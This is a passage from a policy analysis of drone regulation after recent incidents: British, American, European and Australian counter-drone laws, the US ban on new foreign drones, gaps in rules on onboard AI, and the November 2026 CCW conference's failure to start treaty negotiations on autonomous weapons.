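Paterson and Khalil call Britain arguably the most proactive country in dealing with hostile drones, and attribute this to the Gatwick incident. The government closed several legal gaps and wrote a national counter-drone strategy. In 2021 Parliament passed the Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act, which gave police more powers, including the power to order a drone pilot to land.

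Gatwick probably sped up these changes more than it caused them. Ministers had banned drones within a kilometre of airports that July and had spent the summer consulting on new police powers. Within three months of the closures, they extended the no-fly zones to about five kilometres. The Act took 28 months, although the government had already worked out much of what it wanted.

Britain has kept adding measures even though it has not had a deadly drone attack. In January 2026 it began requiring Remote ID on most new types of drone. In July the communications regulator, Ofcom, proposed a licence for drone-detection radar at prisons, power stations and airports, according to sUAS News' *Protection for prisons, power stations and airports against hostile drones* (2026). In November the government put nearly £2 million into a London trial of equipment that reads drones' "numberplates" from further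 away, according to Ingham's *Government backs nearly £2m trial to help police detect drone numberplates* (2026). Blake (2026), in *‘Nuisance drones’ are in the UK government’s crosshairs*, links the funding to incidents at Heathrow airport and at concerts.

### American police and the World Cup

Until recently, an American police officer who brought down a drone risked breaking federal law. Destroying an aircraft in flight is a crime, and a drone counts as an aircraft. Intercepting the signals between a drone and its pilot could also violate the Wiretap Act, which protects private communications. In 2018, Congress exempted two federal departments from these laws, but not local police.

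The Biden administration asked Congress in 2022 to let some local forces use counter-drone systems. Congress approved no such measure until December 2025, six months before the World Cup. The Safer Skies Act exempts state, local and tribal forces from both laws if their officers complete federal training, according to Fox Rothschild's *Counter Drone Technology Coming to Your Town* (2026).

More than 30 governors wrote to congressional leaders in September 2025 to ask for a law like the Safer Skies Act, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) considers the Act largely the result of their campaign. Senator Gary Peters introduced the bill in October. National law enforcement and public safety associations then urged Congress to include it in the annual defence law, citing increasingly sophisticated misuse of drones. When President Trump signed it on 18 December, he said the country would host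 "numerous major events that necessitate new authorities to combat emerging security threats" (The Droning Company, *Safer Skies Act Signed Into Law*, 2025).

A planned event can evidently help prompt regulation, as a disaster can. The World Cup opened what John Kingdon calls a policy window for a proposal that had gone unadopted for years. Politicians could expect blame if they ignored the governors and an attack then happened during the tournament. Unlike a disaster, the tournament also had a known start date.

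Despite the deadline, the law was not working on time. The FCC clarified the rules on counter-drone equipment only in July 2026, when the tournament was well under way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) describes the resulting system, which includes privacy safeguards and reporting requirements for police.

In his order of June 2025, Trump had given a wider set of reasons for acting, including drug smuggling, deliveries to prisons and unidentified flights over military bases. He also told officials to train police for the World Cup and the 2028 Olympics. In 2016 Congress had required the FAA to create a process for restricting drone flights over sensitive sites such as power stations. Almost nine years later the FAA had still not formally proposed a rule, so Trump ordered it to do so promptly.

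### The American ban on new foreign drones

On 22 December 2025 the FCC added all foreign-made drones to its Covered List, a register of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable security risk. New models of listed equipment can't get the authorisation required for sale in the United States. The listing named the Chinese makers DJI and Autel, but it also covered drones from friendly countries. People could still use drones they already owned, and shops could still sell models that already had authorisation (FCC, 2025).

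The date came from a law Congress passed in December 2024, which gave security agencies a year to review DJI and Autel. After that, the FCC would have to list both companies even if the agencies had found nothing. Officials made their decision two days before the deadline and went much further than Congress had required.

The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) gives their reasons. Officials warned that foreign governments might collect data from drones over American soil, disable them through software updates or use them in an attack. They mentioned the World Cup, the Olympics, drug cartels, and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, where cheap commercial drones "have caused significant loss of life". They also wanted an American drone industry that could supply the country in wartime, and argued that this required ending imports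 of new foreign models.

The exemptions suggest that industrial policy was a major reason for the ban. The ban exempts drones assembled in the United States with at least 65 per cent American components by value. The FCC says a foreign manufacturer can also win approval after it commits to moving production to the country. Moving production could reduce the risk of Chinese spying, but it would do little to make the drone less useful to an American terrorist.

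In January 2026 the FCC also exempted drones that the Pentagon had cleared for its own use, and in July it extended that exemption to the start of 2028. It exempted toy drones in June, when the Pentagon decided that "unsophisticated, low-risk toys" were no danger to national security (Shepardson, 2026, *US agency removes Chinese toy drones from import ban list*).

The FCC's ban on Chinese drones protects American companies, and the agency boasts that more than $4 billion has flowed to them since December. Techdirt's *The Trump FCC’s Chinese Drone Ban* (2026) dismisses the policy as a "sloppy, protectionist mess", but protection and security can both be real motives. A country that might fight China has good reason not to depend on Chinese drones, whether or not criminals ever misuse them.

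Two further proposals would apply to models already on sale. One, dated 17 July 2026, covers foreign drones that already have authorisation and communications and video equipment made by DJI, according to Akin's *FCC Seeks Comment on Limiting Continued Importation and Marketing*. The other is the plan to ban foreign "military-grade" drones. The comment periods for both had closed by early September, and it appears that no final decision had been made on either by early December.

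DJI has been challenging the original listing since February 2026, both at the FCC and in a federal appeals court, according to *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup*. The FCC asked the court to dismiss the case because one of its bureaus had made the decision and the full commission had not yet reviewed it.

### Europe and Australia

In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones flew into Poland. Later that month drone sightings closed Copenhagen airport for several hours, and in early October sightings stopped flights at Munich two nights in a row. Officials suspected Russia in several of the airport cases but did not publicly prove it. Some of the sightings may have been mistakes.

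Within a week of the Munich closures, the German cabinet approved a bill to let the federal police shoot down drones. Germany has also moved to amend its Aviation Security Act so that the armed forces can act against drones over important domestic sites. This was a considerable step because the German constitution tightly limits what soldiers may do inside the country.

The EU's main response, the European Drone Defence Initiative, is a plan to link detection and defence systems across the continent. Paterson and Khalil wrote in March 2026 that it had stalled because governments were not coordinating or giving it enough political support. They also doubt that it would work against drones launched by extremists inside Europe, because its main purpose is to counter Russian incursions. The EU can set standards for drones sold in its single market, but member states run their own police and armies,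 which makes a shared defence much harder to agree on.

Energy companies and other operators of essential services now want to protect themselves from drones, and some utilities have asked for permission to shoot them down, according to Reuters' *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026). Kristian Ruby, who runs the electricity industry body Eurelectric, warned that "hybrid attacks", meaning hostile acts short of open war, could cause heating outages this winter. After more than 30 interviews, Reuters found that counter-drone technology was maturing faster than the rules on who may use it.

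Since August 2026, designated operators in France have been able to seek official permission to counter drones near protected sites, according to EconoTimes' *France Sets Limits on Drone Defense as Germany, Austria Weigh New Powers* (2026). Germany and Austria were considering similar changes in October.

Australia is at an earlier stage. Its armed forces are buying counter-drone systems, some for domestic sites, and the government is considering giving them to police too. Radio jammers remain illegal except under narrow exemptions. Paterson and Khalil present the plans as a response to drone incursions around the world, and mention more drone flights in Sydney airport's no-fly zone in 2023. No single incident seems to have prompted the plans.

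### Did any of the rules follow deaths?

The table sorts the measures by their main trigger. Some of the classifications are debatable, because several measures had more than one trigger and governments don't always state their real reasons.

| Measure | What prompted it | Kind of trigger | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Remote ID, required by Congress in 2016 | Reports of drones near aircraft, and growing use | Disruption without deaths | How people fly |
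| British Act of 2021 | Gatwick closures, on top of existing plans | Disruption without deaths | Who may stop a drone |
| US airspace order, June 2025 | Smuggling, unidentified flights, the World Cup and the Olympics | Disruption and planned events | Where people may fly, and policing |
| Safer Skies Act, December 2025 | The World Cup, and pressure from governors and police | Planned events | Who may stop a drone |
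| US listing of foreign drones, December 2025 | Fear of Chinese control, and support for American industry | Foreign threat and trade rivalry | What companies may sell |
| German reforms, from October 2025 | Airport closures and suspicion of Russia | Disruption and foreign threat | Who may stop a drone |
| European Drone Defence Initiative, 2025 | Russian drones over Poland, and airport closures | Foreign threat and disruption | Shared defences |
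| French law, August 2026 | Fear of hybrid attacks on essential services | Foreign threat | Who may stop a drone |
| Australian plans | Incursions at home and abroad | Disruption without deaths | Who may stop a drone |

No measure in the table was prompted mainly by domestic deaths from drones. This is strong evidence against the claim that governments make rules only in response to casualties, at least if "rules" includes Remote ID and police powers.

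Casualties in Ukraine may have prompted the drone measures of 2025 and 2026, particularly in Europe, where officials feared that Russia would bring the war to them. Thalidomide similarly changed American law although most of its victims lived abroad. But foreign casualties don't explain the older drone rules. Congress required Remote ID three months before the battle of Mosul began, and Britain responded to Gatwick when few voters had heard of an FPV drone.

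The pattern also depends on the kind of rule. Police powers are relatively easy to pass because police want them and most drone owners never expect to face them. A limit on sales imposes costs on manufacturers and customers, so they have strong reason to fight it. The one broad sales ban in the table hit Chinese companies hardest, and they have little influence in Congress. It also gave their American competitors generous exemptions.

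So far, governments have readily acted before a deadly attack when the burden fell on foreigners or on people already breaking the rules. None has put broad limits on sales of its own companies' drones to prevent their use in killing civilians, and it is unclear whether that would take a large number of deaths.

### Does any law deal with the AI on board?

Several laws deal with parts of the problem, but no major national law appears to restrict the sale of software or small computers on the grounds that they could help a drone choose a target.

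The American ban covers foreign-made "critical components" such as flight controllers, navigation systems, sensors and cameras, and their software. The list does not name AI or the small computers that run recognition programs, but it is open-ended, so officials could add them. Even then, the ban would still apply only to foreign-made components, so modules made in the United States would stay on sale. People could also still download any free program that runs on ordinary hardware.

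The proposed ban on "military-grade" drones comes closer to regulating onboard autonomy, because it would cover swarming drones. The FCC (2026) defines these as drones that coordinate with each other and respond to changing conditions without human intervention or, if armed, synchronise their targeting. The definition draws on the US arms-export list, which already controls exports of drones with this kind of autonomy but does not govern domestic sales.

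The FCC's definition is both too broad and too narrow for this purpose. It also covers light-show drones, which follow choreography written in advance, but it would not obviously cover a single drone that recognised and attacked a person without help from other drones. The proposal exempts American products, so American-made swarms would remain legal.

The EU's AI Act does little to fill the gap. It excludes systems that companies make solely for military purposes, and it leaves most requirements for AI in civilian drones to aviation law. Aviation regulators mainly want to prevent accidents, but software that flies a drone safely can also help its user kill someone.

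Export controls restrict the hardware more directly, but they usually depend on who is buying it. Since 2022 the United States and its allies have banned sales to Russia of many ordinary electronic components, including processors. Russia still obtained the Nvidia modules in its Zaporizhzhia drones. Such controls can raise prices and cause delays, but they are much less likely to stop a determined government from getting a cheap product that is widely available elsewhere.

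China began controlling exports of some drones and parts in 2023. It said it wanted to prevent their use for non-peaceful purposes, and later banned exports of any civilian drone that the seller knew was for military use. These are among the few sales rules that explicitly concern converting civilian drones into weapons. The war in Ukraine and China's trade dispute with the United States were both likely reasons for them. But both armies in Ukraine have kept relying on Chinese parts.

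A better rule for the computers would be hard to write, because the modules go into classroom robots, factory cameras and farm machines, and almost none of their buyers want a weapon. Since 2018, a simpler American law has banned people from flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached, whatever software it uses. The law puts no burden on robotics companies, but it works mainly by punishing people after they break it.

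### Could the rules prevent a deliberate attack?

Remote ID and geofencing do little to stop an attacker, who can ignore Remote ID and disable geofencing, but they still help indirectly. If most drones over a stadium identify themselves, police can quickly rule out people who flew there by mistake and concentrate on the unidentified drones.

Police could use their powers to stop an attack in progress if trained officers with suitable equipment were nearby, which is realistic at a World Cup final but much less so at a village fete. Officers seized hundreds of drones during the tournament, all of them unarmed, so the seizures show that the new system can deal with ordinary offenders but not how it would cope with an attack. Bringing down a drone is also dangerous because it could fall on the crowd.

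Many counter-drone systems detect or jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Both armies in Ukraine have found that these systems are less effective against drones that don't use one. A law that lets more police use jammers therefore helps more against the drones that hobbyists fly today than against those that armies are developing. Paterson and Khalil recommend combining several kinds of equipment, since none can deal with every drone, but each addition costs money and needs trained staff.

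The American import ban would take years to have much effect on attacks, if it ever did. It leaves existing drones in use, and small workshops like those in Ukraine are unlikely to apply to the FCC for authorisation. The FCC has also started proceedings against a company it accuses of falsely claiming to make its drone in the United States, which shows that even a rule about where drones are made can be difficult to enforce.

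Ordinary policing, together with laws on explosives, probably does more than drone law to prevent deliberate attacks. Police have foiled plots in Western countries, but they depend on the attacker making a mistake or attracting attention beforehand.

### The case for acting first, and the objections

Paterson and Khalil argue that governments still have time to prepare before domestic extremists become better at using drones. They want each country to set up a national counter-drone unit and governments to agree on common safety features for manufacturers to build in. They also propose measures on 3D printing. In a piece on counter-drone capabilities published on the opening day of the World Cup, the Atlantic Council warned against waiting for a disaster and argued that the tournament's security showed the need for wider protection.

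Drone law takes a long time to work, which is another good argument for starting early. The United States took more than seven years to get from the Remote ID requirement to full enforcement, and Britain took more than two to pass an Act after Gatwick. A government that began only after an attack might spend several years without the protection voters were demanding. It might also rush through a ban on whatever the last attacker had used.

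Acting early also harms people who have done nothing wrong. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, opposed the federal counter-drone powers of 2018, partly because journalists use drones to film things that officials would rather hide. A police officer with the legal power to bring down dangerous drones could use it to block embarrassing footage by claiming that the drone was dangerous.

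Police drone detection also raises concerns about intercepting communications. On 24 November 2026 the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that police may generally use cameras, microphones, radar and public Remote ID broadcasts to detect drones without breaking federal communications law. According to IANS, they also warned that equipment that obtains the contents of a drone's communications can violate the Wiretap Act unless an exception applies, and that state eavesdropping laws may also apply. The distinction is sensible, but members of the public cannot tell which kind of equipment the police are using.

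American hobbyists have mostly objected to Remote ID. Tyler Brennan, who owned a racing-drone shop, sued the FAA, arguing that making pilots broadcast their location was a warrantless search. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge in 2022, reasoning that people can expect little privacy while flying drones in the open. Trump's 2025 order gives the objection more force because it directed the FAA to give police automated, real-time access to the personal information linked to Remote ID signals, subject to privacy safeguards.

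Companies that use drones are more concerned about the sales rules. The law firm Pillsbury calls the proposed definition of "military-grade" "extremely broad" and expects it to affect purely commercial products. Thermal cameras and laser scanners are standard equipment for inspecting roofs and mapping land, according to DroneDeploy's *The FCC's "military-grade" drone proposal*. DroneDeploy has an interest in the outcome because it sells software to people who do this work, but its description of the market is accurate. American police and rescue teams also depend heavily on DJI drones, so a measure meant to improve security could deprive them of equipment they use to find missing people.

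FDD (2026), a submission from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, supports a ban but wants a "clear, concise, capability-based definition". It accepts that not every drone able to lift a heavy load is a threat. A definition based on what a drone can do would fit the danger better than one based largely on where it came from, but only if the FCC also applied it to American drones. That would give the proposal many more opponents in Washington.

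CTIA, the trade body for mobile phone companies, has asked the FCC to reconsider four of the actions it took to put the Safer Skies Act into effect. Counter-drone equipment that interferes with radio signals could also disrupt phone service, including emergency calls, so the industry has a legitimate interest in how police use it.

Time limits would address some of these objections. The defence law that contained the Safer Skies Act renewed the federal departments' own counter-drone powers only through 2028, according to Route Fifty's *Defense law includes expanded counter-drone authority* (2026). Congress will therefore have to decide whether to renew them at about the time of the Los Angeles Olympics. By then it will have several years of evidence about how officers used them, but also another major event to protect.

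## Why have civilian deaths not produced a treaty on autonomous weapons?

Civilian deaths have not produced a treaty on autonomous weapons mainly because the countries that most want these weapons can veto one. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, four months after a Russian drone built to choose its own target killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. A majority wanted to start negotiating binding rules but settled for two more years of work on a text that may never be binding.

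The conference is a fair but limited test of the claim that governments regulate once civilians have died. It followed only three deaths, and the evidence about how the drone worked had been public for just 12 weeks. Governments often take longer than that to change their position on a weapon.

### The consensus rule and the experts' text

The CCW is a framework treaty from 1980. Its parties add protocols, each on one kind of weapon, and a protocol binds only the countries that join it. The parties need consensus even to start negotiating a new protocol.

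The parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Their previous review conference, in December 2021, also ended without a ban. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots*, lists the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the opponents. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument", according to United Nations (2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a voluntary code, so countries could accept the word even though they disagreed about which they wanted.

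The experts met for 30 days over three years and adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. They worked from the idea that governments should ban autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest. France said the report confirmed this two-tier approach, according to a transcript of a preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). But the ICRC argued that the experts had failed to agree on any specific bans and only restated general principles, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). Both descriptions are defensible, because using weapons that can't comply with the laws of war is already illegal, so a rule against them adds no new ban.

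The ICRC wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose behaviour their users can't predict. The final text omitted the ban on unpredictable weapons, despite its wide support. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the report. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

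The experts agreed on more detail about the weapons that would stay legal. They said armies should keep these under responsible human command, limit the types of target and the area and duration of an attack, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. They also recommended precautions against biased data and against operators trusting the software too readily. The drones sent to Zaporizhzhia had no radio link for calling them off. That seems hard to reconcile with this advice, although "where feasible" is open to interpretation.

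The report's definition covers weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. It excludes attacks in which people have chosen the specific target and the timing. According to another United Nations transcript, the group's chair stated for the record that choosing only a category of target does not exclude a weapon from the definition. A drone that looks for propane tanks would therefore be covered, but one with terminal guidance probably would not be if a pilot had picked the target.

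### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a binding protocol within a year. The table sets their plan beside the alternatives, based on documents that Nihon Jiji Shimbun compared.

| Plan | What the experts would write | Deadline | Days of meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
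| The seven countries | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Slower plan for a protocol | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| What the conference adopted | An instrument whose legal force remains open | 2028 | 10 a year |

Estimates of support vary because people have counted different things. Stop Killer Robots' campaign briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says that 130 countries favour a binding instrument in principle. Human Rights Watch counted 76 that wanted to move to negotiations, including a majority of CCW parties (70 of 128). During the conference, the campaigners counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) notes that this included states merely open to negotiating one.

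The largest majority came in a committee of the UN General Assembly on 29 October, when 163 countries voted to urge the CCW's parties to negotiate an instrument. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine countries, including China, abstained. The five votes against could not stop the resolution in the General Assembly, but a single objection would have been enough to block it in the CCW.

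*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final night. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. He writes that a clear majority supported the slower plan for a protocol at the start of the week, but that by Thursday evening its main provisions were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disagreement. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they had been removed by 3:30.

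Some of this account is based on closed meetings and informal conversations. But the conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The parties disagreed so widely that they never adopted an agenda.

The experts now have until 2028 to write the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. That recommendation requires consensus too, so Russia and the United States can each still block it. The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

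The experts' new task goes further than the old one, since they will draft the instrument itself and not just its elements. The Zaporizhzhia deaths probably had little to do with this. The parties had already set out in this direction in 2023. At the September meeting, about two weeks after the New York Times reported on the drone, thirteen governments, including Russia, the United States, China and Austria, gave their views on the next step without mentioning the strike. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that the experts' chair, Robert in den Bosch, predicted in March that governments would miss the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding agreement. He made that prediction before the Zaporizhzhia deaths, and the outcome was close to what he expected.

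### Why governments disagree

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly called for bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons in August, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). The ICRC mainly worries that AI may act in ways that neither its developers nor its users control. Austria adds that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way. Many supporters of such rules think time is short, because armies will be far less willing to give up a weapon once they depend on it.

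Russia told the September meeting that the laws of war already fully apply to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions. It wants each state to decide how people should control these weapons. Russia also argued that the weapons could reduce harm, and the United States said before the conference that well-used autonomy can lower the danger to civilians. That may be true, but nobody has yet shown it in a war.

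The United States argued, more practically, that governments could update a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. Ratification can be slow. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, for example, took nearly three years to come into force. But the United States also proposed working on a first version until the end of 2029, so its plan might not have produced usable rules any sooner than a protocol.

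Governments other than Russia and the United States also had reservations. Turkey, where the Kargu-2 is made, said in September that the experts' work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. India warned against stigmatising new technology and asked for more time to deliberate. Japan and South Korea stressed the need to keep the major powers involved. If Russia had given way in the early hours of Saturday, another government might well have objected.

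### Who is responsible for an autonomous strike?

One view is that a treaty is unnecessary because existing law already binds the people who use these weapons. A commander must direct attacks only at military targets, verify those targets as far as possible and call off an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm. These duties apply whether the commander sends a soldier, a missile or a drone that picks its own target. A state is also responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual committed a crime.

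Castellanos-Jankiewicz raises the main objection, which concerns intent. If a drone kills someone unforeseeably while out of contact, prosecutors may find that nobody intended that attack. He also objects that the experts' report places no responsibility on the companies that build the systems.

The gap is narrower than this suggests. Judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the war crime of attacking civilians, although the International Criminal Court's statute normally requires intent and knowledge. A court could therefore examine the decision to send the drones to Zaporizhzhia. It would be much harder to prosecute someone who launched a well-tested weapon in an apparently empty area if it then behaved unexpectedly.

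A treaty could help by making the launch itself illegal. If it required a radio link or banned unpredictable weapons, investigators would only have to show that an army had used a forbidden weapon, and the operator's state of mind would matter much less. This is a better argument for a treaty than the claim that existing law doesn't cover autonomous weapons.

But existing law already forbade the attacks on civilians around Kherson, and it was not enforced. A new treaty would not by itself provide enforcement.

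### Lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

Governments have agreed to ban other weapons, in one case before armies had used them widely.

| | Harm beforehand | Where governments agreed it | Position of the United States, Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Almost none | Inside the CCW | All joined |
| Anti-personnel landmines, 1997 | Very large numbers of civilians killed or maimed over decades | Outside the CCW | None joined |
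| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Thousands of casualties, mostly civilians | Outside the CCW | None joined |
| Autonomous weapons | Two soldiers and three civilians in the two reported fatal cases | No treaty so far | The United States and Russia oppose binding rules, and China has been non-committal |

The laser protocol, which had 111 parties by May 2026, bans weapons designed to blind people permanently. It shows that governments can outlaw a weapon before it has harmed many people. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. The United States and China had both developed such lasers, but neither relied on them. The ban still let armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even if those lasers occasionally blinded someone. Generals also had reason to fear that their own soldiers would be blinded.

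Landmines had been killing civilians for decades, often long after the wars had ended. In the mid-1990s the Red Cross estimated that mines killed or injured around 2,000 people a month. The CCW's parties responded in 1996 by tightening restrictions on mines, but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to write a treaty of their own, and 122 countries signed it in December 1997.

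Much the same happened with cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave many unexploded. Israel's use of them in southern Lebanon in 2006 caused an outcry, but the CCW's parties could not agree that November to negotiate a ban. Norway started separate talks, and 107 countries adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. In 2011 the CCW's parties tried to agree on a weaker text, which the United States supported. Countries that wanted a full ban blocked that text, so military powers aren't the only countries that the consensus rule can help.

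Treaties made without those powers can still influence them. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but it almost entirely stopped using anti-personnel mines after the Gulf War of 1991. But this influence can weaken when a government feels threatened. In November 2024 the United States approved sending such mines to Ukraine, and several European countries have since left the treaty because they fear Russia.

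### Too few deaths, distant victims or military interest?

The small number of deaths probably made it easier to put off a treaty on autonomous weapons, but it doesn't explain the result in Geneva very well. The CCW's parties banned blinding lasers, which had harmed hardly anyone, but did not ban landmines, which were causing more casualties every day than the two reported autonomous attacks have caused altogether.

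Distance also only partly explains the lack of a treaty. The victims of landmines lived mostly in countries such as Cambodia, Angola and Afghanistan, far from the Canadian, Norwegian and Austrian diplomats who led the campaign for a ban. But campaigners could show voters the injuries of many survivors, and the diplomats' own armies could do without the weapon. Deaths in Chicago or Moscow might affect American or Russian policy more than deaths in Zaporizhzhia have, but they could also persuade those governments that they need better autonomous weapons to defend themselves.

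Military interest is the explanation that best fits the cases. The great powers accepted the ban on a weapon they hardly valued but stayed out of the treaties on weapons they wanted to keep. They have more reason to want autonomous drones than most earlier weapons, because the drones resist jamming and need fewer pilots. They also worry about one another. Only 35 of the 85 countries at an international summit in 2026 signed a declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The United States and China did not sign, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*, which describes a fear of falling behind rivals.

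American policy has moved away from international rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States supported a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against a similar one a year later, saying it might lead to a system of global governance. The change of president is a much more likely reason for this shift than anything that happened on a battlefield.

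The consensus rule lets a few countries block a treaty for everyone, so campaigners want to go round it. According to Stop Killer Robots, 65 parties could use Article 8 of the CCW to have the UN convene a negotiating conference, and 70 had already said they wanted negotiations. But under Article 8, governments adopt new protocols the same way they adopted the original convention, which was by consensus, so opponents would probably claim a veto there too. A separate treaty, or one negotiated through the General Assembly, would avoid that problem.

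South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September against moving them elsewhere, out of concern that the main military powers would stay away. Other countries share that concern. The choice is between a strong treaty without the countries that build most of the weapons and a weak text with them. The landmine treaty suggests that a strong treaty can do some good without those countries, at least in peacetime. More deaths might persuade hesitant governments to choose the strong treaty, but there is little reason to expect them to change the minds of governments with vetoes.

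### Would a treaty reach armed groups or lone attackers?

A treaty would have little direct effect on non-state actors, who can't join one. A 2001 amendment extended the CCW to civil wars, where it applies to insurgents as well as governments, at least in countries that accept the amendment. But each new protocol can set its own scope, so the drafters would have to decide whether rules on autonomous weapons covered insurgents. Even if the rules did cover them, a group that already bombs villages would be unlikely to comply.

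A few armed groups might voluntarily renounce autonomous weapons. Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, has persuaded dozens of armed groups to renounce anti-personnel mines. But others have kept making mines from ordinary materials, and could similarly fit ordinary drones with software.

The laws of war don't cover a person planning to attack a parade in a country at peace. Murder and bomb-making are already crimes, whether or not the weapon picks its own target. A treaty could require governments to outlaw private work on autonomous weapons, which might let police step in earlier. But the law could also apply to people who build farm robots.

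The larger benefit would be indirect. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* mentions the fear that extremist groups will acquire the technology, and they would most likely get it from armies. If armies never mass-produced drones that target people, there would be far fewer to steal or buy. The two-tier approach would achieve this only if it banned weapons that target people, as the ICRC wants, and the experts did not agree to that in September. A treaty that only regulated such drones would let factories go on making them, and its rules on how soldiers should use them would not restrain anyone who later stole or bought them.
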